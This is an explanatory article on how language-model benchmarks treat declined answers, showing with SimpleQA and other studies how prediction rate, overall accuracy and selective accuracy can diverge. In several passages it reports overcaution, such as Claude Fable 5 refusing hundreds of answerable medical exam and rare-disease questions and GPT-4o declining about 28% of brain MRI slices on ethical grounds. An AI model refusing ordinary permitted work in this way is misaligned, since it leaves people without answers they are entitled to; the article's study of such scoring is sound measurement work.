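# Declining to answer and forced guessing in language-model tests: why the share of questions answered and accuracy can move in opposite directions

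## How a model's reply to a test question becomes a score

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually summarize each model's results in one accuracy figure. But a model may decline to answer a question, or produce text that contains no identifiable answer. How often this happens depends partly on the prompt, the text the tester gives the model. Two prompts built around the same questions can therefore lead a model to answer different numbers of them, in which case the two accuracy figures don't measure quite the same thing.

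*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) presented SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them, "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", can illustrate the steps between prompt and score. The answer is Michio Sugeno.

### One question, three prompts

A zero-shot prompt gives the model the question, with or without instructions, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved examples, called demonstrations, before the question. The tester may also add a strict instruction about the form of the answer.

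| Prompt | Text that the model receives | A plausible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | The 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award went to Michio Sugeno, a Japanese researcher known for his work on fuzzy logic. |
| Few-shot | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? → George Eliot. Who painted *Guernica*? → Pablo Picasso. Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? → | Michio Sugeno |
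| Zero-shot with a strict answer format | Respond only with the person's full name. Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? | John Hopfield |

The replies in the table are invented, and the last one is wrong. Any of the three prompts could also draw "I don't know", and it would take an experiment to find out whether some draw it more often than others. The table shows only a difference in form, with one reply a full sentence with extra detail and the others just a name.

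How a model handles these prompts depends on its training. A base model has gone through only pretraining, which fits it to a large body of text by next-word prediction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare such a model to autocomplete in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a paper in *Nature*. Given only the question about the Rosenblatt Award, a base model continues it the way such text tends to continue, which may mean the answer but may equally mean four more trivia questions or a paragraph on the history of the prize. An instruction about format has a limited effect, because a base model treats it as more text to continue. Demonstrations instead give the model a pattern to continue. After two questions that each end in an arrow and a name, the most likely text after a third arrow is a name.

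An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on requests and suitable responses, so that it treats the prompt as a request. It normally replies to a question given on its own, often in whole sentences and sometimes with a preamble, but a one-line instruction is often enough to make it give only a name. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 instruction-tuned models on 56 benchmarks without demonstrations, using instructions such as "Respond only with the author's full name." In a side test, they had one small model, Phi-3.5 Mini, judge whether online comments were toxic by answering true or false. Almost none of its replies could be read as an answer when it had neither demonstrations nor a format instruction, but nearly all could when it had the instruction alone.

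### Why test prompts came to contain examples

The practice of putting demonstrations into test prompts goes back to base models, especially OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit into the model's input, typically 10 to 100. They drew the demonstrations at random from each task's training set and left the model's weights unchanged.

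LAMBADA, one of their tasks, shows what the examples were for. The model must supply the last word of a passage, but nothing in the passage indicates that the answer should be a single word, so a language model also assigns probability to longer continuations that make sense. Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank sentences, each followed by an arrow and the missing word. GPT-3 got 86.4% right with several such examples, 76.2% with none, and 72.5% with only one. Brown and colleagues suspected that models need several examples to recognize the pattern.

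On factual questions, the gains from demonstrations varied widely. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 71.2% with many, while accuracy on WebQuestions rose from 14.4% to 41.5%. The demonstrations did not contain the answers to the test questions, so they must have helped the model use what it had already stored. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data. If the problem was style, part of the 27-point gain came from learning what an acceptable answer looks like. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) went further, arguing that GPT-3 was often not learning the task from the examples at all, and that simple prompts without examples could match or beat prompts with them.

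The original reason for demonstrations weakened as instruction-tuned models became the norm. In the documentation for *simple evals*, its library of benchmark tests, OpenAI describes few-shot and role-playing prompts as "carryovers from evaluating base models" and favors zero-shot prompts with simple instructions. Few-shot prompts are still used, which is one reason published scores for the same benchmark can come from quite different prompts.

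### Reading an answer out of the reply

After a model replies, a person or a program must decide whether the reply is correct. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a widely used program for running benchmarks, describe one difficulty behind most scoring methods in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). The same idea can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are the language models being tested. Human graders avoid this circularity but cost too much for routine use. In practice, testers either grade the text the model generates or compare the probabilities it assigns to a fixed set of options.

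The simplest way to grade text is string match, which mechanically compares the reply with the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Michio Sugeno", exact match gives the point to a reply of "Michio Sugeno" but not to a full sentence that correctly names him. A looser rule that looks for the name anywhere in the reply would accept the sentence, but it would also accept "It was not Michio Sugeno."

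Such mismatches can distort whole benchmarks. Desai and colleagues dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the scores reflected compliance with the answer format more than ability. Several of the four had inherited a limit of 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply from an earlier test suite that used few-shot prompts. The limit was ample when the examples in the prompt kept replies short, but a zero-shot reply, written without such examples, could reach it before giving the answer if it opened with an explanation. On another of the four, models were told to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route. Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52.

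A second language model can do the grading instead. It receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and returns a verdict. It can easily grade the full sentence about Sugeno, but it makes mistakes of its own.

Comparing option probabilities needs no generated text at all. Suppose the tester turns the award question into multiple choice. For each option the tester appends the option's text to the prompt, runs the model, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token of the option in view of everything before it. For a prompt *x* and an option made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, the option's score is the sum of the logarithms:

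$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Each extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below one, which puts long options at a disadvantage. If the correct answer, "Michio Sugeno", breaks into four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and "John Hopfield" into two with 0.3 and 0.6, the products are about 0.13 and 0.18, so the wrong name scores higher. Dividing each log score by the number of tokens reverses the result, because the geometric mean probability per token is 0.60 for Sugeno and 0.42 for Hopfield. Brown and colleagues used this correction for most of their multiple-choice tasks. For a few others, they divided the option's probability by its probability after a neutral cue such as "Answer:", which removes the advantage of phrases that are common in any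 context.

Choices like these can change scores substantially. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models on ARC, a set of school science questions, using two common prompt styles. In one, the model completed the question with the text of an answer. In the other, the prompt listed the options under letters. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% in the completion style and 81.3% with lettered options, while Falcon-7B dropped from 40.2% to 25.9%, about the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

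Option scoring always returns an answer, because one option always scores highest, even when the probabilities are nearly equal. The model can decline only if the tester lists "I don't know" among the options. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial providers do not give. Testers of those models have to score generated text instead, which allows the model to decline.

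### SimpleQA and its three grades

Wei and colleagues designed SimpleQA to reward a model for answering the questions it can answer correctly and declining the rest. They therefore needed questions that had one indisputable answer and that a model had a fair chance of getting wrong. Human annotators wrote the questions while seeing replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one model got it wrong. A second annotator then answered each question independently, and it stayed in the set only if the two answers agreed. From a further check on 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the items are faulty.

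SimpleQA is less varied than its size suggests. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions, with corrected answers and fewer near-duplicates.

A grading model sorts each reply to a SimpleQA question into one of three grades:

- **Correct**: the reply fully contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
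- **Incorrect**: the reply contradicts the reference answer, even if it does so with a hedge.
- **Not attempted**: the reply does not fully give the reference answer, but does not contradict it either.

Both the bare name "Michio Sugeno" and the long sentence containing it are graded correct. "John Hopfield" is graded incorrect, and so is "I think it was John Hopfield, but I am not sure", because the hedge does not cancel the wrong name. "I don't know" is graded not attempted, and so is advice to look the winner up online. This third grade covers any reply without a gradable answer. *Cortex* (October 2026) still uses the same three grades in its grading prompt and counts replies that are too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted.

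Wei and colleagues checked the grader informally by reading 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of the grades. Haas and colleagues looked for replies that are hard to grade. They had the grader judge the same replies ten times, at a setting that makes its output more random, and examined the cases where its grades varied most. Approximate numbers, long replies with additional facts, and replies that challenged the question caused disagreement. The revised grading prompt therefore limits the grader to the part of a reply that directly answers the question, and the revised answer key gives acceptable ranges for many numbers. For example, a reply of 8,333 United Nations volunteers, where the original key had 8,282, used to be graded wrong and is now graded right. The two checks are compatible because most replies are easy to grade and the doubtful ones are concentrated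 in particular kinds of reply. A model that produces many of those will have a less certain score.

### Three rates from ten replies

Suppose a model receives ten such questions. It answers four correctly and two incorrectly, replies "I don't know" to three, and hits the length limit on one before giving an answer. A tester can compute three rates from these six gradable answers and four non-answers.

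| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction rate | gradable answers ÷ all questions | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Overall accuracy | correct answers ÷ all questions | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
| Selective accuracy | correct answers ÷ answered questions | 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 67% |

The prediction rate, also called coverage or answer rate, measures only how often the model gives an answer, right or wrong. Overall accuracy keeps every question in the denominator, so the three admissions of ignorance and the broken-off reply each lower the score as much as each of the two errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that most leaderboards use "accuracy" in this sense. Selective accuracy, which some authors call precision, leaves out the non-answers, so it measures how reliable the model is when it does answer. It is undefined for a model that answers nothing, because the denominator is zero. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues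 report the two accuracies as "overall correct" and "correct given attempted", and combine them into a single F-score.

Overall and selective accuracy are nearly equal for a model that seldom declines. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra Pro declined one of 137 questions and had an overall accuracy of 92.7% and a selective accuracy of 93.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 declined 20.4% of the questions and got 24.8% wrong, so it was right on 54.8% of all questions but 68.8% of those it answered. It was tested through an access route whose prompt nobody had recorded, so some of the declining may be due to the route rather than the model.

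## Why answering more questions can raise one accuracy figure and lower the other

Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 79.6% of the Australian clinical questions and got 68.8% of those right. The product of the two figures is 54.8%, its accuracy over all the questions. This works for any model on any test, because the number of answered questions cancels out. With *C* correct answers, *E* errors and *N* questions in total,

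$$\frac{C}{N} = \frac{C+E}{N} \times \frac{C}{C+E}$$

Overall accuracy equals prediction rate times selective accuracy. The prediction rate is at most 1, so selective accuracy can never be lower than overall accuracy, which provides a quick check on published figures. For GPT-4o, the original SimpleQA paper by Wei and colleagues lists 38.2% correct overall but 38.0% correct among attempted questions, which is impossible. The same row lists 60.8% of all questions as answered incorrectly, which implies that 38.6% of attempted questions were answered correctly. The F-score in that row also fits this figure.

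A model can reach the same overall accuracy by answering many questions with moderate accuracy or fewer with high accuracy, and neither accuracy figure measures how well it chooses which questions to decline. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second has higher overall accuracy (72% against 4.95%) but lower selective accuracy (90% against 99%). However, it might also reach 99% selective accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

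Overall accuracy is the prediction rate multiplied by selective accuracy, so it rises whenever the prediction rate grows by a larger factor than selective accuracy shrinks. If a prompt doubles the number of answers and selective accuracy drops by a third, overall accuracy rises by a third.

### When a prompt only adds answers

Suppose a new prompt leaves every existing answer as it was and draws out some extra ones. Write *p*₁, *a*₁ and *s*₁ for the prediction rate, overall accuracy and selective accuracy under the old prompt, and *a*₂ and *s*₂ for the two accuracies under the new one. The extra answers cover a share *d* of all questions, and a fraction *m* of them are correct. This fraction is the marginal accuracy. Then

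$$a_2 = a_1 + d\,m \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_2 = \frac{p_1 s_1 + d\,m}{p_1 + d}$$

Overall accuracy rises if even one extra answer is correct. The new selective accuracy is a weighted average of the old one and the marginal accuracy, so it moves toward the marginal accuracy:

$$s_2 - s_1 = \frac{d}{p_1 + d}\,(m - s_1)$$

When a model answers more questions, its accuracy over all questions rises if any of the extra answers are correct, but its selective accuracy (the share of its answers that are correct) falls if the extra answers are less accurate than the old ones. The two figures therefore move in opposite directions whenever the accuracy of the extra answers is between zero and the old selective accuracy, which is a wide range for a model that is usually right when it answers.

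In the ten-question example, the model got four of its six answers right and replied "I don't know" to three other questions. Suppose a new prompt turns those three replies into answers:

| Extra answers that are correct | Marginal accuracy | Overall accuracy | Selective accuracy | How the model had chosen what to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 40%, unchanged | 44%, lower | It declined only questions it would have got wrong |
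| 1 of 3 | 33% | 50%, higher | 56%, lower | Better than chance |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 60%, higher | 67%, unchanged | No better than chance |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 70%, higher | 78%, higher | Worse than chance: it declined questions it was good at |

Three questions are too few to judge a real model. The last column also applies only to the questions that the model started answering under the new prompt, and the model may still be declining others that it would answer well.

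A model's choice of which questions to decline should be compared with declining at random, which removes correct and wrong answers in proportion and so leaves selective accuracy about the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that declining at random would still lower wrong answers as a share of all questions, often called the hallucination rate, "without improving a single decision".

Testers can measure marginal accuracy by making a model answer the questions it had declined. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) reports such a test of Qwen3-8B, which answered questions from retrieved documents and could decline when the documents seemed insufficient. The model got 53.84% right on the questions it chose to answer and 10.94% on those it had declined. Answering everything would have raised its overall accuracy and lowered its selective accuracy.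 The large gap between the two figures means the model had chosen fairly well which questions to decline.

A model can also choose reasonably well which questions to skip, but skip so few that doing so barely changes its accuracy. In *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 97.4% of the questions with 76.1% accuracy, and its accuracy on those it skipped was 46.4%. Its reported accuracy over all questions was 75.4%, so skipping raised its selective accuracy by only 0.7 points.

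The formulas work in reverse when a prompt removes answers. Sinha and McDonald (2026), in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, gave 13 models questions about radiology reports, a quarter of which the reports did not answer. When they added a demonstration of an unanswerable question to a prompt that already had two answerable ones, the models declined 272 answerable questions that they had answered before. They also gave a net 55 fewer answers to questions that the reports did not answer. Each answer was scored from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the reference answer. The 272 withdrawn answers had averaged 0.701, and the answers that stayed averaged 0.745. That difference was within the range of chance, so the models had become more cautious without becoming detectably better at picking out their weak answers.

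### When the answers themselves change

In practice, a new prompt usually changes some of the old answers. A model may give a different answer or decline a question it used to answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told open models to answer only if their probability of being correct was above a stated threshold. Raising the threshold should only remove answers, but models broke this pattern on up to 40% of their questions, for example by declining at a lower threshold and answering at a higher one. Moon also found that answers changed between prompts enough to affect whether the models seemed good at choosing which questions to answer.

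The change in overall accuracy then has two parts, which a tester can separate by comparing the replies question by question:

- **Different answers**: on questions answered under both prompts, the number correct under the new prompt minus the number correct under the old one.
- **More answers**: the number correct on questions answered only under the new prompt, minus the number correct on questions answered only under the old one.

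The change in overall accuracy is the sum of the parts divided by the total number of questions. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions under the old prompt and gets 40 right, then answers 80 under the new prompt and gets 46 right. It answered 55 questions under both prompts, getting 37 right under the old one and 33 under the new one. It stopped answering five questions, three of which it had got right, and answered 25 new ones, getting 13 right. The net gain of six correct answers is a gain of ten from answering more questions minus a loss of four from changed answers to the 55 it answered both times.

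A tester who had only the totals would see 20 more answers and six more correct ones, a ratio of 30%. This ratio, the change in overall accuracy divided by the change in prediction rate, can be called the net marginal accuracy. Here it is lower than the model's accuracy on the newly answered questions, which was 52% (13 of 25). When the prediction rate rises, the net figure still determines which way both accuracies move. Overall accuracy rises if the net figure is above zero, and selective accuracy falls if the net figure is below the previous selective accuracy. Unlike a true marginal accuracy, the net figure can be negative or exceed 100%, because it also includes changes on questions that were not newly answered.

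Sinha and McDonald split their scores in much the same way, except that their second part also includes questions with no answer in the report, for which declining earns full credit. The demonstration of an unanswerable question lowered the average score by 0.0126. Changes in whether the model answered lowered it by 0.0127, and changes in the answers themselves raised it by 0.0001. For the two answerable demonstrations, the split depended on the scoring method. Under word overlap, 64% of the gain came from decisions about whether to answer. Under a score that compares the medical findings mentioned in the answers, 73% came from better answers. The split therefore means little until the tester has chosen a scoring method.

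An improvement that looks like better abstention can also come from changes in the answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues studied TruthRL, a training method that rewards correct answers and penalizes errors but not abstentions. They compared it with the untrained model, withholding that model's answers with the highest semantic entropy until both systems answered the same share of questions. Semantic entropy is high when repeated replies differ in meaning, which is treated as a sign of low confidence. In both systems, about 84% of the declined questions were ones the untrained model had got wrong. TruthRL had a lower error rate on average because training had corrected more answers than it had made wrong, by a margin equal to about 5% of the questions TruthRL answered.

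In the last row of the table, both accuracies rose because the original choice of which answers to give was bad. They can also rise because the choice improves. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, kept one model's answers to trivia questions fixed and changed only the program that decided which of them to release. When a trained selector replaced a simpler confidence filter, the prediction rate rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Overall accuracy therefore rose from about 15.6% to 26.4%. The net marginal accuracy is slightly above 100%, so the selector must have held back some wrong answers that the filter had released, as well as adding new answers.

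### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to always answer. The selective accuracies below are calculated from their figures.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, bare question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
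| o4-mini, bare question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told always to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22.1% |
| o4-mini, told always to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20.3% |

With only the questions in the prompt, o4-mini led GPT-5-mini by 4.6 points on overall accuracy. Its answers were only about half as likely to be correct as GPT-5-mini's, but it gave 2.6 times as many. When told to guess, both models answered nearly everything, so o4-mini lost this advantage. GPT-5-mini gained 5.8 points and o4-mini lost 0.4, which put GPT-5-mini ahead by 1.6 points.

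GPT-5-mini's prediction rate rose by 61.7 points, from 36.8% to 98.5%, while its overall accuracy rose by 5.8 points. Dividing 5.8 by 61.7 gives a net marginal accuracy of about 9%, which means the model gave between nine and ten additional wrong answers for every additional correct one. Overall accuracy rose because this marginal accuracy was above zero, but selective accuracy fell by half because it was far below the earlier selective accuracy of 43.5%.

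The published totals don't show how much of the change came from answering more questions and how much came from changing earlier answers, but they limit how much the distinction could matter. If GPT-5-mini had lost one point of its original 16 by changing earlier answers, 6.8 points would have to come from the newly answered questions, for an accuracy of 11% on them. Even if all its correct answers under the second prompt were on newly answered questions, its accuracy on them would be 21.8 divided by 61.7, or about 35%, which is still below its 43.5% accuracy on the questions it first chose to answer. GPT-5-mini therefore did worse on the questions it had first declined, however much its earlier answers changed.

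GPT-5-mini appears to have chosen which questions to answer better than chance, but not perfectly. If its answers stayed the same between prompts, declining at random would have given it a selective accuracy of about 22% at its original prediction rate. Declining only questions it would have got wrong would have kept all its correct answers (21.8% of the questions) and wrong answers to another 15%, for a selective accuracy of 59%. Its actual selective accuracy, 43.5%, is a little over halfway between the two. When allowed to decline, it gave only 37% as many answers as when told to guess, but about 73% as many correct ones.

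The first comparison of selective accuracies, 43.5% against 21.2%, is therefore a poor measure of GPT-5-mini's advantage in knowledge. It compares GPT-5-mini's accuracy on only the questions it did not decline with o4-mini's accuracy on almost the whole test. When both models answered nearly everything, GPT-5-mini's lead shrank from 22 percentage points to less than two.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gave earlier figures for the same two models, listing GPT-5-mini as gpt-5-thinking-mini. GPT-5-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and left 52% unanswered. For o4-mini, the figures were 24%, 75% and 1%. These results differ from those of the later run, but o4-mini again had higher overall accuracy and much lower selective accuracy, at about 24% compared with 46%.

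Selective accuracy can also rank models in the wrong order, as it did for two of the larger models in the *Nature* paper, even though it put GPT-5-mini in front from the start. Kalai and colleagues report each model's share of correct answers, and also that share minus the share of wrong ones, so the other rates can be calculated. With the bare questions, Claude Opus 4.5 got 37% right and about 30% wrong, while GPT-5 got 49% right and about 44% wrong. This put Claude slightly ahead on selective accuracy, 55% to 53%. When told never to abstain, Claude got 46% right and GPT-5 got 50%, which matches their order on overall accuracy. Kalai and colleagues ran these models on default settings and did not intend a controlled ranking, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair. A model that declines a third of the questions can look better or worse than it would if it had to answer them all, depending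 on which figure the tester uses.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* that when prompts made five models decline more questions, their overall accuracy fell and their selective accuracy rose.

### Simpson's paradox and sampling noise

A reversal between two accuracy figures can look like Simpson's paradox, in which one option is better within every group of cases but worse when the groups are pooled. The paradox arises when the options have different mixes of easy and hard cases. It can affect selective accuracy, because a prompt that leads a model to skip hard questions changes the mix. In this invented example, a test has 100 easy and 100 hard questions:

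| Prompt | Correct among easy questions answered | Correct among hard questions answered | Correct among all answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| B | 85 of 100 (85%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |

With prompt A, the model does better on both kinds of question but has lower selective accuracy, because it answers all the hard ones. Overall accuracy cannot reverse in this way when both prompts are used on the same test. Each kind of question then has the same weight for both prompts, so if the model gets more of each kind right with one prompt, it also gets more right in total. Overall accuracy is 60% with prompt A and 45% with prompt B.

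The change in ranking between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini was a change in overall accuracy on a fixed set of questions, so Simpson's paradox cannot explain it. Nor is the paradox needed to explain why GPT-5-mini's two accuracies moved in opposite directions. This could happen on a test with a single topic, as long as the model can answer some questions correctly and is more likely to decline those it would get wrong. To check a comparison for Simpson's paradox, a tester can compute selective accuracy separately for each kind of question. If one prompt gives higher selective accuracy on every kind but lower selective accuracy overall, the reversal comes from differences in the mix of questions answered under each prompt.

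Sampling noise shrinks as a test grows, while the effect of extra answers stays the same size. For a model that gets about a fifth of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions right, the standard error of overall accuracy is about 0.6 points, far smaller than o4-mini's original lead of 4.6 points. GPT-5-mini's later lead of 1.6 points would be slightly under two standard errors of the difference if the two models had each answered a separate set of questions once. But they answered the same questions, and Kalai and colleagues averaged two replies to each. Their permutation test randomly swaps the two models' results on each question and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. For both leads, this happened less than 1% of the time.

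Selective accuracy is noisier when a model declines often, because it is based on fewer answers. GPT-5-mini answered about 1,590 of the bare questions, so its 43.5% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Net marginal accuracy is even noisier when the prediction rate hardly changes. For o4-mini, accuracy over all questions fell 0.4 points while the prediction rate rose 2.2 points, which gives a net marginal accuracy of about −18%. Chance could easily account for that loss, which is about 17 questions out of 4,326, so the negative figure is weak evidence that the instruction to guess made the model miss questions it had answered correctly.

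## What counts as not answering

These comparisons depend on which replies count as answers. Recoding a reply from wrong to unanswered leaves overall accuracy unchanged but lowers the prediction rate and raises selective accuracy. If a scoring program cannot read a correct answer and treats it as missing, overall accuracy falls along with the prediction rate.

### Four kinds of non-answer

| Kind | Example | What it suggests about the model's knowledge |
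|---|---|---|
| Abstention: the model declines because it does not know or is unsure | "I don't know who won in 2010." | It would probably do worse here than on the questions it answers |
| Policy refusal: the model treats the request as something it should not answer | "I can't help with questions about this pathogen." | Very little |
| Unreadable format: the scoring program cannot find an answer | A paragraph where the program expects a letter | Nothing until someone reads the reply, which may contain the right answer |
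| Cut-off reply: the text hits a length limit before the answer | Half a page of working | Little, except that the model needed more room |

Even an abstention is imperfect evidence of ignorance. Qwen3-8B still got about 11% right when it had to answer the questions it had declined.

Policy refusals can depend more on a question's topic than on its difficulty. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave the model 1,273 questions from MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fable 5 refused 222 and got 36 wrong, so its accuracy was 79.7% over all questions and 96.6% over those it answered. GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models all correctly answered the same 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. Even if those 215 include all 36 of its wrong answers, all three models got at least 179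 of the 222 refused questions right. Preclinical science questions made up 92% of the refusals but only 45% of the questions Fable 5 answered. Nobody knows how it would have done on the refused questions, but 79.7% is a poor estimate of its medical knowledge.

Unreadable replies have more varied causes. In *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*, Khalid, Wölker and colleagues (2026) asked 19 open models whether a medical paper's abstract reported a link between a given pathogen and a given disease. The models had to give their verdict in a fixed format, but some wrote prose explanations instead, and others, especially Qwen2.5-72B when told to reason step by step, printed a Python function. The parser, the program that extracts the answer, also made mistakes. If a model repeated part of the prompt, including a sample verdict,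 and then ran out of room, the parser could mistake the sample for the model's own verdict.

The number of replies cut off depends on the token limit as well as the model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) gave reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, up to 10,000 tokens on questions that had no answer. It counted replies still unfinished at that limit separately from abstentions and invented answers. Moon allowed only 256 tokens and, to see how much the cut-off replies mattered, scored them all once as abstentions and once as errors. Under a rule that penalized errors, every model's average score was below zero both ways, and also when a deterministic program did the grading.

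### Five replies under three coding rules

Suppose the correct answer to a question is Paris, and the prompt requires the reply to end with a line containing "ANSWER:" and the city. The table applies three coding rules to five possible replies. The phrase list treats any reply containing "I'm not sure" or "I'm sorry" as a non-answer. The strict parser reads only the final line. The model grader follows the original SimpleQA instructions.

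| Reply | Phrase list | Strict parser | SimpleQA grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably Paris, but I'm not sure." | Non-answer | Non-answer | Correct |
| "I'm sorry, I can't advise on this." Then, on a new line, "ANSWER: Paris" | Non-answer | Correct | Correct |
| "The city is Paris." | Answer | Non-answer | Correct |
| "Paris or Lyon." | Answer | Non-answer | Incorrect |
| An empty string | Answer | Non-answer | Not attempted |
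| **Prediction rate** | **60%** | **20%** | **80%** |

*Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (2024) used a list of twelve phrases, including both in the example, to measure how often models hedged. The list suits that purpose, but using it to count non-answers would discard hedged answers, including correct ones. It also depends on exact wording, so it includes "I'm not sure" but not "I am not sure". The SimpleQA rule makes more sense for measuring knowledge, because a model that replies "probably Paris" has produced the answer. A tester interested in confidence can record the hedge separately.

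A refusal followed by an answer causes a similar problem. Okonkwo and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if the provider's stop signal marked it as one or its text matched a list of keywords. The keyword rule could exclude a reply from selective accuracy if it contained an apology followed by the right letter. They also found the opposite order on another medical test, where 39 of the 305 replies marked as refusals contained substantial clinical reasoning that the service had blocked.

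The original SimpleQA grading prompt by Wei and colleagues marks a reply with two candidate answers as incorrect. The revised prompt by Haas and colleagues marks it as not attempted unless the reply settles on one candidate, so that listing several guesses never earns credit. In the table, this change would lower the prediction rate from 80% to 60%, raise selective accuracy from 75% to 100%, and leave overall accuracy at 60%. Neither prompt gives partial credit for narrowing the answer to two cities.

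Incomplete answers can also be graded as either incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, both SimpleQA prompts count "Malia" alone as incorrect, but count a reply as not attempted if it names Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other child. The much shorter grading prompt in *Cortex* lists incomplete answers as incorrect. Its "not attempted" grade covers both not knowing and refusing, so the resulting prediction rate doesn't distinguish between them.

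A parser can recover many correct answers given in the wrong format. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, uses a series of rules that accept the full text of an option in place of its label, a label in parentheses at the end of a sentence, and even a typesetting command that has lost its first letters. The program does not judge the meaning of an explanation, so a reply that fits none of the rules scores zero. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) compares three parsers on the same test and warns that their results have different denominators, because each parser scores a different set of replies.

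An empty string doesn't show why it is empty, so the tester also needs the stop signal returned with it. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, each time returning no text and the stop signal "refusal". But providers label refusals differently, and *JudgeSense* (2026) notes that a program that recognizes only one provider's label will report zero refusals for all the others. An empty answer field can also be an abstention. When *JMed48k* removed the images from its questions, GPT-5 models sometimes returned a correctly structured reply that left the answer blank and noted that the figure was missing.

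RareBench also shows that it is easy to confuse the denominator when most replies are missing. Okonkwo and colleagues report that Fable 5's first diagnosis was right 0.36% of the time, and say this figure is based on the six replies they could score. No number of correct answers out of six gives 0.36%, but four out of 1,122 does. Four out of six would be 67%.

### Graders that disagree about refusals

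Model graders handle unusual wording better than phrase lists do, but they need to be checked against human judgments. For *AbstentionBench* (2025), human annotators labeled 300 replies as full, partial or no abstention and discussed every disagreement. The team then compared candidate graders' labels with the human ones.

Graders can also give a refusal credit for the text around it. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), refusals should have scored 1, but some scored 2 or 3, especially those that included related facts or specified what information was missing. Refusals averaged from 1.14 with Claude Sonnet as grader to 1.41 with Claude Opus.

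Sometimes the grader fails to reach a clear verdict. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds an "unknown" grade for replies that the grader cannot match to the reference answer, and averages three gradings of each reply. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) records "not attempted" whenever the grader produces no usable verdict. This simple rule makes the tested model appear to decline more often than it did.

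### GPT-4o and the unanswered brain scans

The number of times a tester asks also affects the prediction rate. In *Do LLMs Have 'the Eye' for MRI?*, Sozer, Sahin and colleagues (2025) showed 35,711 brain MRI slices to GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini in late 2024. Each model had to identify whether the slice showed a pathology and which type of scan it came from. If a reply lacked the right format, the program asked up to two more times before recording the slice as not answered.

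Grok and Gemini answered every slice on the first request. GPT-4o never answered 10,006 slices (28.02%). The reasons it gave ranged from ethical objections to being unable to decide, and they changed between requests even for the same slice. The count therefore includes both policy refusals and abstentions, and may also include badly formatted answers.

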